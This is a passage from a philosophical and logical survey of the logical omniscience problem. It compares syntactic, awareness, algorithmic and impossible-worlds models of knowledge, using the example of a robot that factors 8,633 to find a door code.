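This natural example of limited reasoning doesn't fit the definition of a belief set as it stands. With modus ponens as the only rule, bel(B, R) contains s, because the definition includes every sentence the rules can eventually derive. Konolige required this closure because it simplifies the logic by letting derived sentences serve as premises, just as base sentences do.

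Modelling the agent requires putting the limit into the rules. Konolige does this for chess with rules that apply only down to a certain depth in the tree of possible moves. Here one could label each sentence with a depth. The base sentences have depth 0, and a conclusion is one level deeper than its deeper premise. If modus ponens applies only when the conclusion would be at depth 2 or less, the agent derives q at depth 1 and r at depth 2, and the rule does not apply again. The resulting set of labelled sentences is closed under the restricted rule and does not contain s.

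The method works because the limit applies to each line of reasoning separately. Suppose the agent also holds t and t → u. The labelled rule then lets it infer u as well as q and r, three inferences in all. If the agent could make only two inferences in total, it might end up with q and r or with q and u, depending on the order. Konolige calls a limit on each line of reasoning local and a limit on the total global, and accepts that deduction structures only approximate agents under a global limit. This restriction is serious because a deadline is a global limit. The robot would face one if the keypad switched itself off after a minute.

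### Knowledge that grows as the agent reasons

*Reasoning Situated in Time I* criticises Konolige for ignoring the effort of deduction, and makes a similar complaint about other theories of limited reasoning, in which agents draw their conclusions instantly. The alternative is to give the agent a different set of sentences at each moment. In the step-logics of *A Preliminary Excursion into Step-logics*, the belief set is finite but changes over time, and the agent never has to deal with all the consequences of its beliefs at once. If the agent with four sentences makes one inference per step, it does not know s at step 2 but does at step 3, so no permanent limit is needed. If the robot at the door tries one prime per step, it adds the sentence "the code is 89" at step 24.

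A full description of one of these moments must also include what the agent has not yet derived. The operator K is poorly suited to this because Kp means only that the agent knows at least p. In *Strongly Complete Axiomatizations of “Knowing At Most” in Standard Syntactic Assignments*, Ågotnes and Walicki add an operator for "the agent knows at most the sentences in X", where X is a finite set. It is true when every sentence on the agent's list is in X. The operator also removes the ambiguity that Moore noticed when a sentence is missing from John's database. Given that John knows at most the sentences in X, a program can conclude that he knows no others.

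K alone cannot express this, since one would need a separate sentence "the agent does not know φ" for each of the infinitely many φ outside X. The new operator has a cost for the same reason. Consider these premises:

- The agent knows p.
- The agent does not know φ (one premise for every sentence φ other than p).

The premises that the agent does not know q, for every sentence q other than p, together imply that the agent knows at most p. No finite number of these premises implies this, because a finite number always leaves out some sentence that the agent might also know. A proof with finitely many steps can use only finitely many premises, so no ordinary proof system can derive everything that follows in this logic.

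Ågotnes and Walicki offer two solutions. One is a rule of inference that takes infinitely many premises. The other is to reserve one atomic sentence that the agent may know, although the logic cannot express that it does. Because the agent might know the reserved sentence, the infinitely many premises no longer imply that it knows at most p, and finite proofs are enough.

Ågotnes later worked with the computer scientist Natasha Alechina on combining these operators with change over time. In their models, an agent can have a finite set of sentences in each state, and a transition between states represents a step of reasoning. One can then state that an agent knows p and p → q now and can know q after one more step.

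### Does the theory predict anything?

A theory that allows an agent to know any set of sentences cannot be wrong about any agent, whereas the possible-worlds theory makes predictions, even if some are false. Ågotnes and Walicki accept that syntactic assignments have no interesting logical properties that the usual language of epistemic logic can express.

Defenders can reply that the predictions come from the rules one assigns to the agent. Kaplan and Schubert (2000) treat the growth of beliefs as a finite computation and leave open which computation it is. If the agent's mechanism satisfies certain conditions, one can reason soundly about the agent's beliefs by running the same mechanism. For example, an engineer with a copy of the robot's division routine can run it on 8,633 to find out what the robot will know when the routine finishes. In *A Computationally Grounded Logic of Awareness*,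 Lorini and Song (2022) similarly use the agent's belief base to compute which sentences the agent is aware of, instead of stipulating them.

This is a good reply for a program whose code is available, but it is weaker for people, because we have to guess their rules of inference from their behaviour. A theorist who adds or removes a rule after every surprising answer can fit any behaviour, just as Elga and Rayo's access tables can become lists of dispositions.

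### Trivial variants of the same sentence

If an agent knows "p and q" but not "q and p", a rule that swaps the two halves of a conjunction easily fixes this. But Bjerring and Schwarz, in *Granularity problems*, argue that there is a deeper problem with treating what people know or believe as if it were as fine-grained as sentences. Noticing that a friend nearly fell is the same as noticing that the friend almost fell. Euclid's discovery that there are infinitely many primes was also his discovery that the number of primes is infinite. If no two sentences had the same content, "Euclid believed that there are infinitely many primes" would attribute to him a belief that could be expressed only in English, which did not yet exist.

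It is tempting to look for something in between, and to count two sentences as having the same content when they are obviously equivalent. The German logician Gottlob Frege proposed a criterion of this kind, on which two sentences have the same content if nobody could regard one as true and the other as false. Bjerring and Schwarz show that no such criterion can work for people of ordinary ability. Their argument uses a chain of equations, and the number on the robot's display provides one:

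1. The number is 8,633.
2. The number is 8,649 − 16.
3. The number is 93² − 4².
4. The number is (93 − 4) × (93 + 4).
5. The number is 89 × 97.

Anyone who remembers some school algebra can see that each line is equivalent to the next. The first and last lines are not obviously equivalent, but if obvious equivalence made contents identical, they would have the same content too, and a robot that knew the number on the display would know its factors. To give them different contents, one has to claim that two neighbouring lines differ in content, although those lines are more obviously equivalent than some pairs that count as the same. Making the boundary vague does not help, because if each pair of neighbours definitely has the same content, then so do the first and last lines.

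Translation causes the same trouble. "There are woodchucks" and "there are whistle-pigs" have the same German translation, though an English speaker could believe one and doubt the other.

Bjerring and Schwarz conclude that every account of content is implausibly coarse or implausibly fine in some cases, so the syntactic theory is no worse than its rivals in this respect. They suggest, among other things, studying relations between sentences, such as saying the same thing, without assuming that the sentences share some further object, the content. Such a relation can vary with context and need not be transitive. A syntactic theorist could adopt this approach and hold that Euclid knew there are infinitely many primes because he held some Greek sentence that, for present purposes, says the same as the English one. The theorist would still have to explain what makes two sentences say the same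 thing. Predicting which keys the robot will press requires no such explanation, since the robot's routines operate on the exact strings in its memory.

### Must the agent have a language of thought?

Many philosophers think of a belief as a representation stored in the mind. The entry on belief in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Kai, who reads that some astronomers no longer classify Pluto as a planet and may store a representation of this fact in memory. The syntactic theory seems to also require that the representation be a sentence in some inner language. This is doubtful for the beliefs of a dog or a baby, and for anything a person stores as a mental map.

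Konolige requires only a set of symbolic expressions that can be constructed by rule and a method for deciding whether each is true in a given state of affairs. Many computer representations that don't look like sentences meet these requirements, including semantic networks, which are diagrams of labelled points joined by arrows. Researchers have translated these networks into ordinary logic. Konolige also follows Moore and Hendrix in holding that only an outside observer needs to know what the symbols stand for, since the agent's programs just manipulate them. He concedes that human belief almost certainly involves much more than a logical language can handle. For example, a sentence is either in the belief set or not, so the model cannot directly represent a belief held with some doubt.

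Another possible reply is that C(w) is only the theorist's record of what the agent knows. Halpern and Pucella's definition does not require the agent to store the sentences, so a theorist could write a list for a dog. But it is hard to see what would make one list correct rather than another. If the dog runs to its bowl when it hears a tin being opened, its behaviour fits "food is coming", "meat is coming" and "dinner is ready" about equally well. The possible-worlds theory has less trouble here, because it treats sentences that are true in the same worlds as one proposition. The objection is therefore strong for animals but very weak for a computer whose stored symbols an engineer can read.

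### Describing a whole situation by sentences

The word "syntactic" has a second use in this literature, unrelated to limited reasoning. In *Towards Syntactic Epistemic Logic*, Artemov (2022) applies it to the way a theorist describes a situation, and proposes that the theorist specify the situation by a set of sentences instead of the usual single Kripke structure. The agents in the situation still obey S5, so they are logically omniscient.

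His example is a coin that has landed heads up. Alice sees the coin and Bob does not. Students of epistemic logic usually draw two worlds for this, one with heads and one with tails, which Alice can tell apart and Bob cannot. In that model, Alice knows that Bob does not know the coin is heads, and Bob knows that Alice knows which way it landed. Neither claim follows from the description. The first fails if we add a third world, where the coin is heads and Bob has secretly looked, and Alice cannot tell this world from the actual one. The description is still true, but Alice no longer knows that Bob is ignorant.

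Artemov then shows when a single model is adequate. An exact model of a set of sentences is a structure with a designated world where the true sentences are just those that follow from the set. A consistent set has an exact model if and only if it is complete, meaning that for every sentence in the language, either the sentence or its negation follows from the set. Every sentence is either true or false at the designated world, so a set with an exact model must be complete. For the other direction, Artemov uses the canonical model, whose worlds are maximal consistent sets of sentences. The consequences of a complete, consistent set form one of these worlds, and the sentences true there are exactly those consequences.

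The description of the coin is incomplete, so it has no exact model. The statement that two agents both know m has no exact model either, because it leaves open whether either agent knows that the other knows m. A description that makes m common knowledge is complete if the language has no other atomic sentences. Artemov thinks that descriptions of most real situations are incomplete, and recommends accepting only what is true in all the models of a description. His argument is therefore an objection to relying on one model, not to the possible-worlds definition of knowledge.

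He also acknowledges that a single model often gives the right answer. In the muddy children puzzle, each child can see whether the others have mud on their foreheads but cannot see their own, and all of this is common knowledge. Specifying which children are muddy completes the description, and the usual model is then exact. But if the father announces exactly how many children are muddy, and the story leaves open whether any child already knew about their own forehead, the initial description is incomplete. The reasoning is still easy. If the father says that k children are muddy, a child who sees k muddy foreheads is clean, and a child who sees k − 1 is muddy.

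Even when an exact model exists, it may be too large to write down. The usual model for n muddy children has 2ⁿ worlds, while the length of the description grows only with the square of n. For 20 children, the model has more than a million worlds, while the description has a few hundred conditions. The rules of poker fit on a page, but Artemov counts more than 10²⁴ possible combinations of hands in a game with four players.

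## Awareness, algorithms and impossible worlds

Three proposals lie between the possible-worlds theory and the syntactic theory. Each keeps a set of worlds that the agent has not ruled out, but adds something to stop the agent from knowing everything that is true in all of them. Halpern and Pucella put all three into one notation, where W is again the set of possible worlds and W′ is the set of worlds that a single agent considers possible. They allow W′ to be empty, and their best-known theorem depends on this.

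### Three truth clauses

**Awareness.** In 1988 Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern added a list A(w) of the sentences the agent is aware of at w. Their clause is:

Kφ is true at w if and only if φ is true at every world in W′ and φ belongs to A(w).

The code is 89 at every world the robot considers possible, so the robot fails to know the code only if "the code is 89" is missing from A(w). One natural way to define A(w) is to count an agent as aware of a sentence when it has the concepts for all the sentence's atomic parts. Most economists who study unawareness do this, and it works for the case of William III and nuclear war. It doesn't work for the robot, which can represent both the code and the number 89. For the robot, we have to leave the sentence out of A(w) until the division routine finishes, and "aware" then means little more than "has worked out".

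**Algorithmic knowledge.** Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi (1994) used an algorithm that takes a sentence and returns "Yes", "No" or "?":

Kφ is true at w if and only if the algorithm returns "Yes" for φ.

This clause does not mention worlds, which matter only for deciding whether the algorithm is sound. A sound algorithm returns "Yes" only for sentences true at every world in W′, and "No" only for sentences false at some world in W′. Suppose the robot's routine tries the primes in order and stops after k divisions. For "the code is 89", it returns "?" if k is less than 24 and "Yes" otherwise. For "the code is 83", it returns "No" once k reaches 23. The routine is sound, and the model describes the robot correctly at every stage.

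A standard example from computer security is the adversary Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao described in 1983, who can split a message into its parts and decrypt anything for which he has the key, but cannot break a cipher. If he intercepts an encrypted message and later a second message that contains the key, he can read the first. Halpern and Pucella model him with an algorithm that tries to derive a given message from the intercepted ones using only these operations. Konolige's deduction model is a special case of using an algorithm to model what an agent knows.

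**Impossible worlds.** Hintikka's proposal of 1975 leaves the usual clause for K alone but lets W′ contain worlds where logic fails. Each impossible world v comes with a list C(v) of the sentences true there:

Kφ is true at a possible world w if and only if φ is true at every world in W′, possible or impossible. At an impossible world v, φ is true if and only if φ belongs to C(v).

Suppose the robot knows that the display always shows a product of two different primes. The smaller prime must be below the square root of 8,633, about 92.9, so it is one of 24 primes. Ignoring everything except the door, we can give the robot 24 worlds. The display reads 8,633 in all of them, and the code is 2 in one, 3 in another, and so on up to 89. Only the world where the code is 89 is possible. Each division that leaves a remainder eliminates one of the others, so after 23 divisions only that world is left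 and the robot knows the code. The routine in the algorithmic model needs one more division, because it has no instruction to stop when a single candidate remains.

### A theorem about all four approaches

These clauses can all describe the same agents, though they look very different. Let F be any finite set of sentences and G any consistent set of sentences that do not mention knowledge. By a theorem that Halpern and Pucella credit to earlier work, each of the three approaches, as well as the syntactic one, has a structure with a world where the agent knows exactly the sentences in F and every sentence in G is true.

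The proof uses a single possible world w and chooses the truth values of the atomic sentences so that G is true there. The rest depends on the approach:

- *Syntactic:* let F be the list of known sentences at w.
- *Algorithmic:* let the algorithm return "Yes" for the members of F and for nothing else. F is finite, so a program can store it.
- *Awareness:* let A(w) be F and let W′ be empty. Every sentence is true at every world in an empty set, because the set contains no world where it is false. The awareness list alone then decides what the agent knows.
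- *Impossible worlds:* let W′ contain one impossible world, and let F be the list of sentences true there.

It follows that no principle about knowledge is valid in the other three approaches, just as none is valid in the syntactic approach. However, the agent in the proof is strange. In the awareness structure it has ruled out every world, including the actual one, and in the impossible-worlds structure it considers only a world that could not exist. A robot of either kind could know both that the display reads 8,633 and that it does not. The theorem shows that the four approaches can represent the same lists, but its proof makes no use of genuine possibilities.

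### Which laws return

If W′ must contain at least one possible world, u, then everything the agent knows is true at u in both the awareness model and the impossible-worlds model. Since the laws of logic hold at u, the sentences the agent knows must be consistent with one another.

An agent's knowledge always meets this requirement, because true sentences cannot conflict. The requirement is demanding for belief, because it rules out even conflicts that nobody has noticed. Frege believed the axioms of his system for years before Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them in 1902, and neither model could represent his beliefs if W′ had to contain a possible world.

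Knowledge is still not closed under known implication. An agent may know p and "if p then q" without knowing q, either because q is missing from the awareness list or because W′ also contains an impossible world where q is not true. So the robot can know the number and the rule without knowing the code.

The impossible-worlds model has one further law, that an agent who knows that it knows φ also knows φ. If KKφ is true, then Kφ is true at every world in W′, including u. Since u is a possible world, Kφ is true there only if φ is true at every world in W′, so the agent knows φ. An awareness structure can break this law, because the list may contain Kφ but not φ. Halpern and Pucella prove that these restrictions, in their general form, are the only ones. They also prove that if W′ must contain every possible world in W, including the actual one, the laws of the two models again coincide, and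 the only law is that whatever the agent knows is true.

The syntactic and algorithmic clauses do not mention W′, so adding a possible world to it changes nothing for them.

### Why probability separates the models

Halpern and Pucella add probability by distributing a total weight of 1 over the worlds in W′. The probability of a sentence is the combined weight of the worlds where it is true. The proof for awareness structures no longer works, because an empty set of worlds cannot have a total weight of 1. The proof for impossible worlds still works, because a single impossible world can be given all the weight.

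Every world in an awareness structure obeys logic, so the laws of probability hold whatever is on the awareness list, and logically equivalent sentences have the same probability. "The code is 89" is true throughout W′ and therefore has probability 1 before the robot has divided anything. The awareness list can prevent the robot from knowing the code, but a robot that chose keys by their probability of success would type 89 immediately. Halpern and Pucella point out that this is correct for objective probabilities, since equivalent sentences really are equally likely, but it is a defect if the probabilities are supposed to be the agent's own degrees of belief.

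The impossible-worlds model does better here. If the robot gives its 24 worlds equal weight, the probability of "the code is 89" starts at 1/24, rises to 1/23 after the robot has tried 2, and so on.

But impossible worlds also permit far too much. Suppose that half the weight is on a possible world where p is true, and half on an impossible world where p and "not p" are both true. Then p has probability 1 and "not p" has probability 1/2. Halpern and Pucella show that, without further restrictions, the only law for the probability of a sentence is that it lies between 0 and 1. A construction similar to theirs shows why. Assign any number from 0 to 1 to each sentence. For each threshold t between 0 and 1, let there be a world where a sentence is true if its number is at least t, and false otherwise. Then pick t uniformly at random. A sentence with the number 0.3 is true when t is at most 0.3,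 so its probability is 0.3. The robot could therefore give probability 0.9 both to the code's being 83 and to its being 89, and it is hard to see why such numbers should count as probabilities.

Elliott (2019), in *Impossible worlds and partial belief*, raises a different difficulty, that under weak assumptions most propositions built from possible and impossible worlds are inexpressible. For example, a language with three sentences has eight possible lists of true sentences. If each list is a world, there are 2⁸ = 256 sets of worlds, and the three sentences express only three of them. Forming new sentences with "and" or "not" is the usual way to express more sets, but it is unreliable here because "p and q" can be false at an impossible world where p and q are both true. A distribution of weight over the eight worlds assigns a number to each of the 256 sets, but it is unclear what it would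 mean for an agent to believe most of them to that degree.

### Choosing a model

Even when the models can represent the same knowledge, they explain ignorance differently. Halpern and Pucella therefore advise choosing a model based on why the agent fails to know something.

If the agent lacks a concept, they recommend an awareness structure. If it lacks time or computing power, algorithmic knowledge is the obvious choice, but only if one knows the algorithm. In their example, Alice wonders whether an eavesdropper, Eve, has decrypted a message. If Eve must be using one of a few algorithms, Alice can model each of them. If Alice doesn't know how Eve works and cares only about the result, she can assign one probability to the worlds where Eve is aware of the message and another to the worlds where Eve is not.

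They recommend impossible worlds when the agent has an imperfect picture of the situation. Suppose one rule permits female students to play sports and another forbids female faculty members from playing. If someone constructs a world for each combination of facts and then applies the rules, one of those worlds will contain a woman who is both a student and a faculty member, so she is both permitted and not permitted to play. The person who wrote the rules may never have noticed the conflict.

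An awareness structure can use a single world to describe somebody who does not know whether a number n is prime. In that world n is prime, but the person is not aware of it. This is how the situation looks to an outsider who knows the answer. But the person considers it possible that n is not prime, and only the impossible-worlds model includes that possibility. Similarly, an engineer who has the robot's program should use the algorithmic model, but the 24 worlds are closer to the robot's own view.

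Halpern and Pucella admit that it is often unclear which impossible worlds to include. They suggest starting with every world that fits a rough description of the situation, then removing those that fail a simple test. For an agent interested in whether each of k numbers is prime, there are 2ᵏ worlds, one for each combination of answers, and only one of them is possible. A simple test might confirm that 3 is prime but not that 2^24,036,583 − 1 is. As the agent puts more effort into the test, it removes more of the impossible worlds.

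### What an impossible world could be

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* lists several definitions of an impossible world, including a way things could not have been and a world where the laws of logic fail. Hintikka wanted worlds whose inconsistency is too subtle to notice, and took them from a construction by the logician Veikko Rantala.

In Rantala's urn models, one tests a sentence by drawing individuals from an urn, with one draw for each "every" or "some". The logical truth "Everyone is identical to someone" needs two draws, and it is true if everybody is available for both. But if one particular person disappears from the urn after the first draw, the sentence is false, because that person could be the one drawn first, and nobody left in the urn is identical to them. An urn that changes only after d draws looks normal to anybody who considers only sentences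 that need d draws or fewer. Hintikka used d as a measure of an agent's logical competence.

Jago objects that urn models treat "and", "or" and "not" in the usual way, so every agent still knows every truth of propositional logic. The models therefore don't help with the lock that requires working through a truth table with 2¹⁰⁰ rows. Jago also doubts that the number of draws measures competence. Suppose a mathematician proves a theorem that needs n draws. If her competence is therefore at least n, then in the model she also knows every unrelated theorem that needs fewer draws and follows from what she already knew.

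Max Cresswell suggested that impossible worlds are worlds where words such as "not" have a different meaning. On Jago's reading, people in these worlds use the logical symbols differently. But first-year students can easily recognise a non-standard truth table, so on this account they could rule out all such worlds and would know every truth of propositional logic. Jago remarks that experience of teaching them suggests they do not.

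Worlds that allow contradictions but keep part of ordinary logic are not enough either. If an agent knows p and "if p then q", then in each of its worlds either q is true or p is both true and false. So the agent must know "q, or both p and not p". Anybody who knew that would normally infer q. To avoid such results, Jago uses what the philosopher Graham Priest calls open worlds, which need not obey any rule of inference.

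### Does this collapse into a list of sentences?

Jago argues that once open worlds are allowed, an account of knowledge no longer needs worlds. In a possible-worlds model, an agent knows the sentences that are true at every world the agent considers possible. Any set of sentences is the set of truths at some open world, so there is an open world where exactly the sentences the agent knows are true. Replacing all the agent's worlds with that one does not change what the agent knows. One can then discard the world and keep only the set of sentences, as the syntactic theory does.

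The argument is correct for the operator K. In the robot's case, a single world replaces the 24. It contains the sentences they share, such as "the display reads 8,633", but no sentence that gives the code, so the robot knows the same sentences as before.

But the 24 worlds also contained information that the replacement lacks. In one of them the code was 83, which represented that the code might be 83 for all the robot knew. If a sentence is possible for an agent when it is true at some world in W′, the replacement world makes all 24 codes impossible for the robot. Jago himself gives this as a reason to keep more than one open world. Probability provides another reason, since every sentence has probability 0 or 1 if there is only one world.

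A defender of the syntactic theory could reply by adding a second list, of sentences the agent has not ruled out, or by attaching a number to each sentence. The threshold construction shows that unrestricted impossible worlds allow any such assignment of numbers, so the worlds again seem to add little. The model must restrict which impossible worlds an agent can consider possible if it is to be more than a complicated way of writing lists.

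Jago proposes that an open world is possible for an agent only if the agent could not find an explicit contradiction in it. Reasoning from a world produces a sequence of worlds, each of which adds one conclusion to the sentences true at the previous world by a single application of a rule. If a contradiction first appears at the 256th world, only an agent with the resources to reason that far can rule out the first world.

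### Bjerring's dilemma

In *Problems in Epistemic Space*, Bjerring argues that a later version of Jago's proposal cannot work. The aim is to describe people who are not omniscient but always see the obvious consequences of what they know. If impossible worlds may break any logical law, the model can also represent people who see no consequences at all. So it has to exclude impossible worlds with obvious faults, and Bjerring proves that this excludes all the other impossible worlds as well.

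Consider first worlds that are complete, meaning that for every sentence, either it or its negation is true. Suppose p, p → q, q → r, r → s and "not s" are all true at such a world. It seems to take three inferences to derive s and reach the contradiction, so somebody who can make only one inference should be unable to rule this world out. But since the world is complete, either q or "not q" is true there:

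- If "not q" is true, p and p → q yield q, which is a contradiction in one step.
- If q is true but "not r" is true as well, q and q → r yield r, which is again a contradiction in one step.
- If q and r are both true, r and r → s yield s, which contradicts "not s" in one step.

The same reasoning works for a derivation of any length. The premises of the first line that is not true at the world are true there, and so is the negation of that line, so a single inference yields a contradiction. An agent who rejects every world that contains a one-step contradiction therefore rejects every inconsistent world and is logically omniscient.

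The robot's world where the code is 83 has the same fault. Since 83 × 104 = 8,632, dividing 8,633 by 83 leaves a remainder of 1. A complete world where 83 is a factor of 8,633 must contain an elementary mistake, such as 8,633 − 8,632 = 0.

An agent can still know too much even if it checks only some of a world's sentences for contradictions. A short refutation can be hard to find because a complete world has infinitely many true sentences, so an agent might search only some of them, such as those up to a certain length. But if it rejects every complete world that has a one-step contradiction among its short sentences, it knows every conclusion that has a proof made up of short lines, however many lines there are. Trial division of 8,633 by 24 primes consists entirely of short lines, so the robot would still know the code at the start.

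The other possibility is to allow incomplete worlds, such as one where "it rains and it is cold" is true and every other sentence is neither true nor false. No contradiction follows from this, but a sensible person would notice that "it rains" ought to be true there too. Suppose the agent rejects every world where one easy inference from true sentences yields a sentence that is not already true. Then the earlier argument applies with a small change. If a world is not closed under logic, some derivation from its true sentences has a first line that is not true there, and one easy inference yields that line. The agent therefore rejects all such worlds and is omniscient again. If the agent does not reject them, the nearly empty world remains in W′. "If it rains, it rains" is not true at that world, so the agent does not know even this simple tautology.

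Bjerring's *Impossible worlds and logical omniscience* (2013) proves that, given certain standard conditions, a model built from possible and impossible worlds can describe omniscient agents or extremely poor reasoners, but none in between. Bjerring concludes that the model must give up the principle that an agent always gains information by eliminating worlds.

### Competence as the ability to reason

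Rasmussen gives the two conditions that a solution has to meet. The first is that a limited agent's knowledge need not obey any closure principle, except the trivial one that an agent who knows φ knows φ. The second is that we can still expect the agent to draw some conclusions. These conditions conflict if both are about what the agent knows at a given moment, but not if the second is about what the agent can come to know by reasoning.

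This is the idea behind dynamic accounts such as the one in Bjerring and Skipper's *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*. If an agent may need a further step to reach even an obvious conclusion, we need not exclude a world just because it lacks that conclusion, so the proof above cannot begin. *Bayesianism for Non-ideal Agents*, by Skipper and Bjerring, applies the same approach to degrees of belief by modelling what an agent can and cannot infer with its limited resources. Mai (2024) develops a similar logic with impossible worlds.

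A dynamic account fits the robot well, because the robot can do division but has not finished. However, the account relies on steps of reasoning, which the step-logics described earlier represent without worlds. The argument for keeping worlds is again that they represent what the agent still considers possible and how probable it is.

### Awareness and topic in recent logics

Recent work has concentrated on agents who lack a concept or are not thinking of a relevant fact. In *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability*, Kubono and Tojo (2025) identify a fault in Fagin and Halpern's clause, using the example of two students in a geometry exam. The students must determine whether the angle x is 30 degrees. It is, and the proof uses the rule that an exterior angle of a triangle equals the sum of the two interior angles not next to it. Both students have learned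 the rule, but one of them is not thinking of it and cannot finish the proof. She is aware of the sentence "x is 30 degrees" because it is in the question, and the sentence follows from what she has learned, so she knows the answer according to Fagin and Halpern's clause.

In Kubono and Tojo's solution, a lack of awareness makes worlds harder to tell apart. Let w be the actual world, and let v be a world that differs from w only in that an intermediate result of the proof, that two of the angles add up to 60 degrees, is false. The student is not aware of that result, so she cannot distinguish v from w. The rest of the proof depends on the result, so in v she could not rule out a third world, u, where x is not 30 degrees. Under their definition, she knows something only if it is true in every world that such a chain can reach. Since u can be reached from w through v, she does not know that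 x is 30 degrees.

This is an improvement for students like her, but an agent in this logic still knows every valid sentence that it is aware of. A robot at the truth-table lock can read all 100 atomic sentences and is aware of any combination of them, so in this logic it knows the answer without checking any rows. Kubono and Tojo deliberately leave out such cases, where the agent lacks the resources to search.

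A second line of work is hyperintensional, meaning it distinguishes between logically equivalent contents. Kubyshkina and Petrolo do this by giving each sentence a topic as well as a set of worlds. The topic of a compound sentence combines the topics of its parts. An agent is ignorant of whether φ is true if it does not grasp the topic of φ, or if φ is true at some of the worlds it considers possible and false at others. William III grasped the topic of war with France but not the topic of nuclear war, so he could know whether a sentence about war with France is true and still be ignorant of whether a longer, equivalent sentence that also mentions nuclear war is true.

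In that logic, too, an agent who grasps the topic of a valid sentence is never ignorant of whether it is true, so the truth-table lock remains a problem. Kubyshkina and Petrolo also study disbelieving ignorance, in which a sentence is true but the agent believes it is false. An agent can be ignorant of a logical truth in this sense, but their example for the standard version is an agent with no accessible worlds, much like the agent in the proof for awareness structures. If the agent considers even one world possible besides the actual one, every logical truth is true in that world, so the agent does not disbelieve it.

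*The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience* combines topics with the ideas that knowledge is fragmented and that new information can defeat what an agent would otherwise learn. Neither addition explains why the robot doesn't know the code. The robot grasps every topic involved, needs only one premise, and has received no information that counts against the answer.

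## Knowing the value of a continuous quantity

The proposals described so far all try to stop a theory from crediting agents with too much knowledge. The syntactic theory has the opposite problem with the robot's position x, because a language has too few sentences to express everything an agent might know about a real number. How serious this problem is depends on whether the theory may use infinite sets of sentences and whether it has to describe single values of x or sets of values.

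### Counting sentences, theories and values

Two infinite sets have the same size if one can pair off their members with none left over. The size of the set of real numbers is called the continuum.

There are as many theories in a countable language as there are real numbers. Number the sentences 1, 2, 3 and so on. A theory either includes or leaves out each one, so we can write it as an infinite sequence of 1s and 0s. Every real number between 0 and 1 also has such a sequence, namely its binary digits. (Some fractions have two binary forms, but there are only countably many of these, which does not affect the count.)

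There are more sets of real numbers than real numbers. Suppose someone pairs each real number r with a set S(r) of real numbers. Let D be the set of every r that does not belong to S(r). If D were S(d) for some number d, then d would belong to D exactly when it did not. So the pairing leaves out D.

| What one counts | How many there are |
|---|---|
| Sentences in a countable language | Countably many |
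| Theories in that language | At most continuum many |
| Values of x | Continuum many |
| Sets of values of x | More than continuum many |

The last row matters because information cells are sets. If only x is in question, every non-empty set of values is a possible state of knowledge about x, and the possible-worlds theory distinguishes all of these states. A syntactic theory with a countable language can distinguish at most continuum many, so most of the states share a theory with other states.

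### A language that compares x with fractions

Now suppose the track has no ends, so x can be any real number. The atomic sentences are "x < q" for each rational number q, and we form the other sentences from these using "not", "and" and "or". The rational numbers are countable, so the language has countably many sentences.

The sentence "x < q" is true to the left of q, and its negation is true at q and to the right. A sentence contains only finitely many fractions. These cut the line into finitely many pieces, and the sentence is either true throughout a piece or false throughout it. Each sentence therefore defines a finite union of intervals with rational endpoints. Each interval includes its left endpoint but not its right, and may go on forever in one direction. The robot's sensor reading is an interval of this kind. No single sentence is true only at √2, or even only at 1/2.

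A theory does better, because it defines the set of values at which all its sentences are true. The theory for √2 contains "x < q" for every fraction q greater than √2, and "not x < q" for every fraction q less than √2. All these sentences are true at √2. There is a fraction between √2 and any other number, and the sentence about that fraction is false at the other number. The same construction works for every real number, so every exact position has a theory that defines it.

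But no theory in this language defines "x is rational". Suppose every sentence in a theory T is true at every rational number, and let φ be one of those sentences. The set where φ is false is also a finite union of intervals. If it had any members, it would contain a whole interval, and so a rational number, but φ is true at all of those. So φ is true at every real number. The same argument applies to every sentence in T, so they are all true at irrational numbers such as √2 as well.

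The difficulty remains in a richer language. If we add addition and multiplication, the single sentence "x × x = 2 and not x < 0" picks out √2. But the logician Alfred Tarski showed that a sentence in this language, even with "for every real number" and "for some real number" added, defines only a finite union of intervals and single points. The endpoints and points are now algebraic numbers, the solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients. If such a sentence is true at every rational number, it can be false at only finitely many points, all of them algebraic. A theory can therefore exclude √2 while keeping all the rational numbers, but it cannot also exclude π, which is not algebraic. We could add "x is rational" as a new atomic sentence, but by the count in the table, some other set would still have no theory.

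Theories can also describe values that do not exist. In the original language one can say that x is not less than 0, but not that x is positive, so add "x > 0" as an atomic sentence. Now consider this list:

- x > 0
- x < 1
- x < 1/2
- x < 1/3, and so on for every 1/n

Every finite part of the list is true of some real number. If 1/n is the smallest fraction in that part, x could be 1/(n + 1). But no real number satisfies the whole list, because every positive number is greater than 1/n for some n. A proof uses only finitely many premises, so nobody can derive a contradiction from the list, and in that sense it is consistent.

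The list extends to a maximal consistent set, which contains either φ or "not φ" for every sentence φ. This set describes a point to the right of 0 and infinitely close to it, even though a maximal consistent set looks like a complete description of a value. The original language has the same fault to the left of each fraction. For example, one can consistently say that x is less than 1/2 but, for every n, not less than 1/2 − 1/n. The original language has one maximal consistent set for each real number, one for a point just below each fraction, one for an x greater than every fraction, and one for an x less than every fraction.

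Adding axioms would not remove the extra sets, because an axiom is a single sentence, and any sentence true at every real number already belongs to all the maximal consistent sets. A theorist who treats these sets as possible worlds has to accept some worlds where x is not a real number.

### Knowing what x is

The possible-worlds theory can represent an agent as knowing a quantity's value without specifying that value. As in Moore's analysis of the safe, an agent knows what x is if there is one number that x equals in every accessible world. The number must be the same across these worlds, since x trivially equals some number in each. *Knowledge and Communication* (Davis 2004) analyses knowing who the President is in the same way.

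Some logicians use a separate operator for this kind of knowledge. Hintikka had already discussed "knowing who", and Jan Plaza introduced an operator for knowing a value in 1989. Ding (2018), in *Epistemic Logic with Functional Dependency Operator*, gives its truth clause as follows, where G is the set of values that variables can take:

Kv(x) is true at w if and only if some a in G is the value of x at every accessible world.

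The short sentence Kv(x) can be true even if the language has no name for a. An engineer could use it to record that a robot knows its exact position, even if the engineer cannot record that position. Kv(x) is false for the robot with the 8-bit sensor, because x takes many values across the remaining worlds.

Ding adds a second operator for knowing how one variable depends on others. Kf(C, d) is true if some function in a specified set F computes d from the variables in C at every accessible world. The robot knows how its sensor reading depends on its position x, because multiplying x by 256 and rounding down gives the reading at every accessible world. It knows no function from the reading to the position, since many positions produce the same reading.

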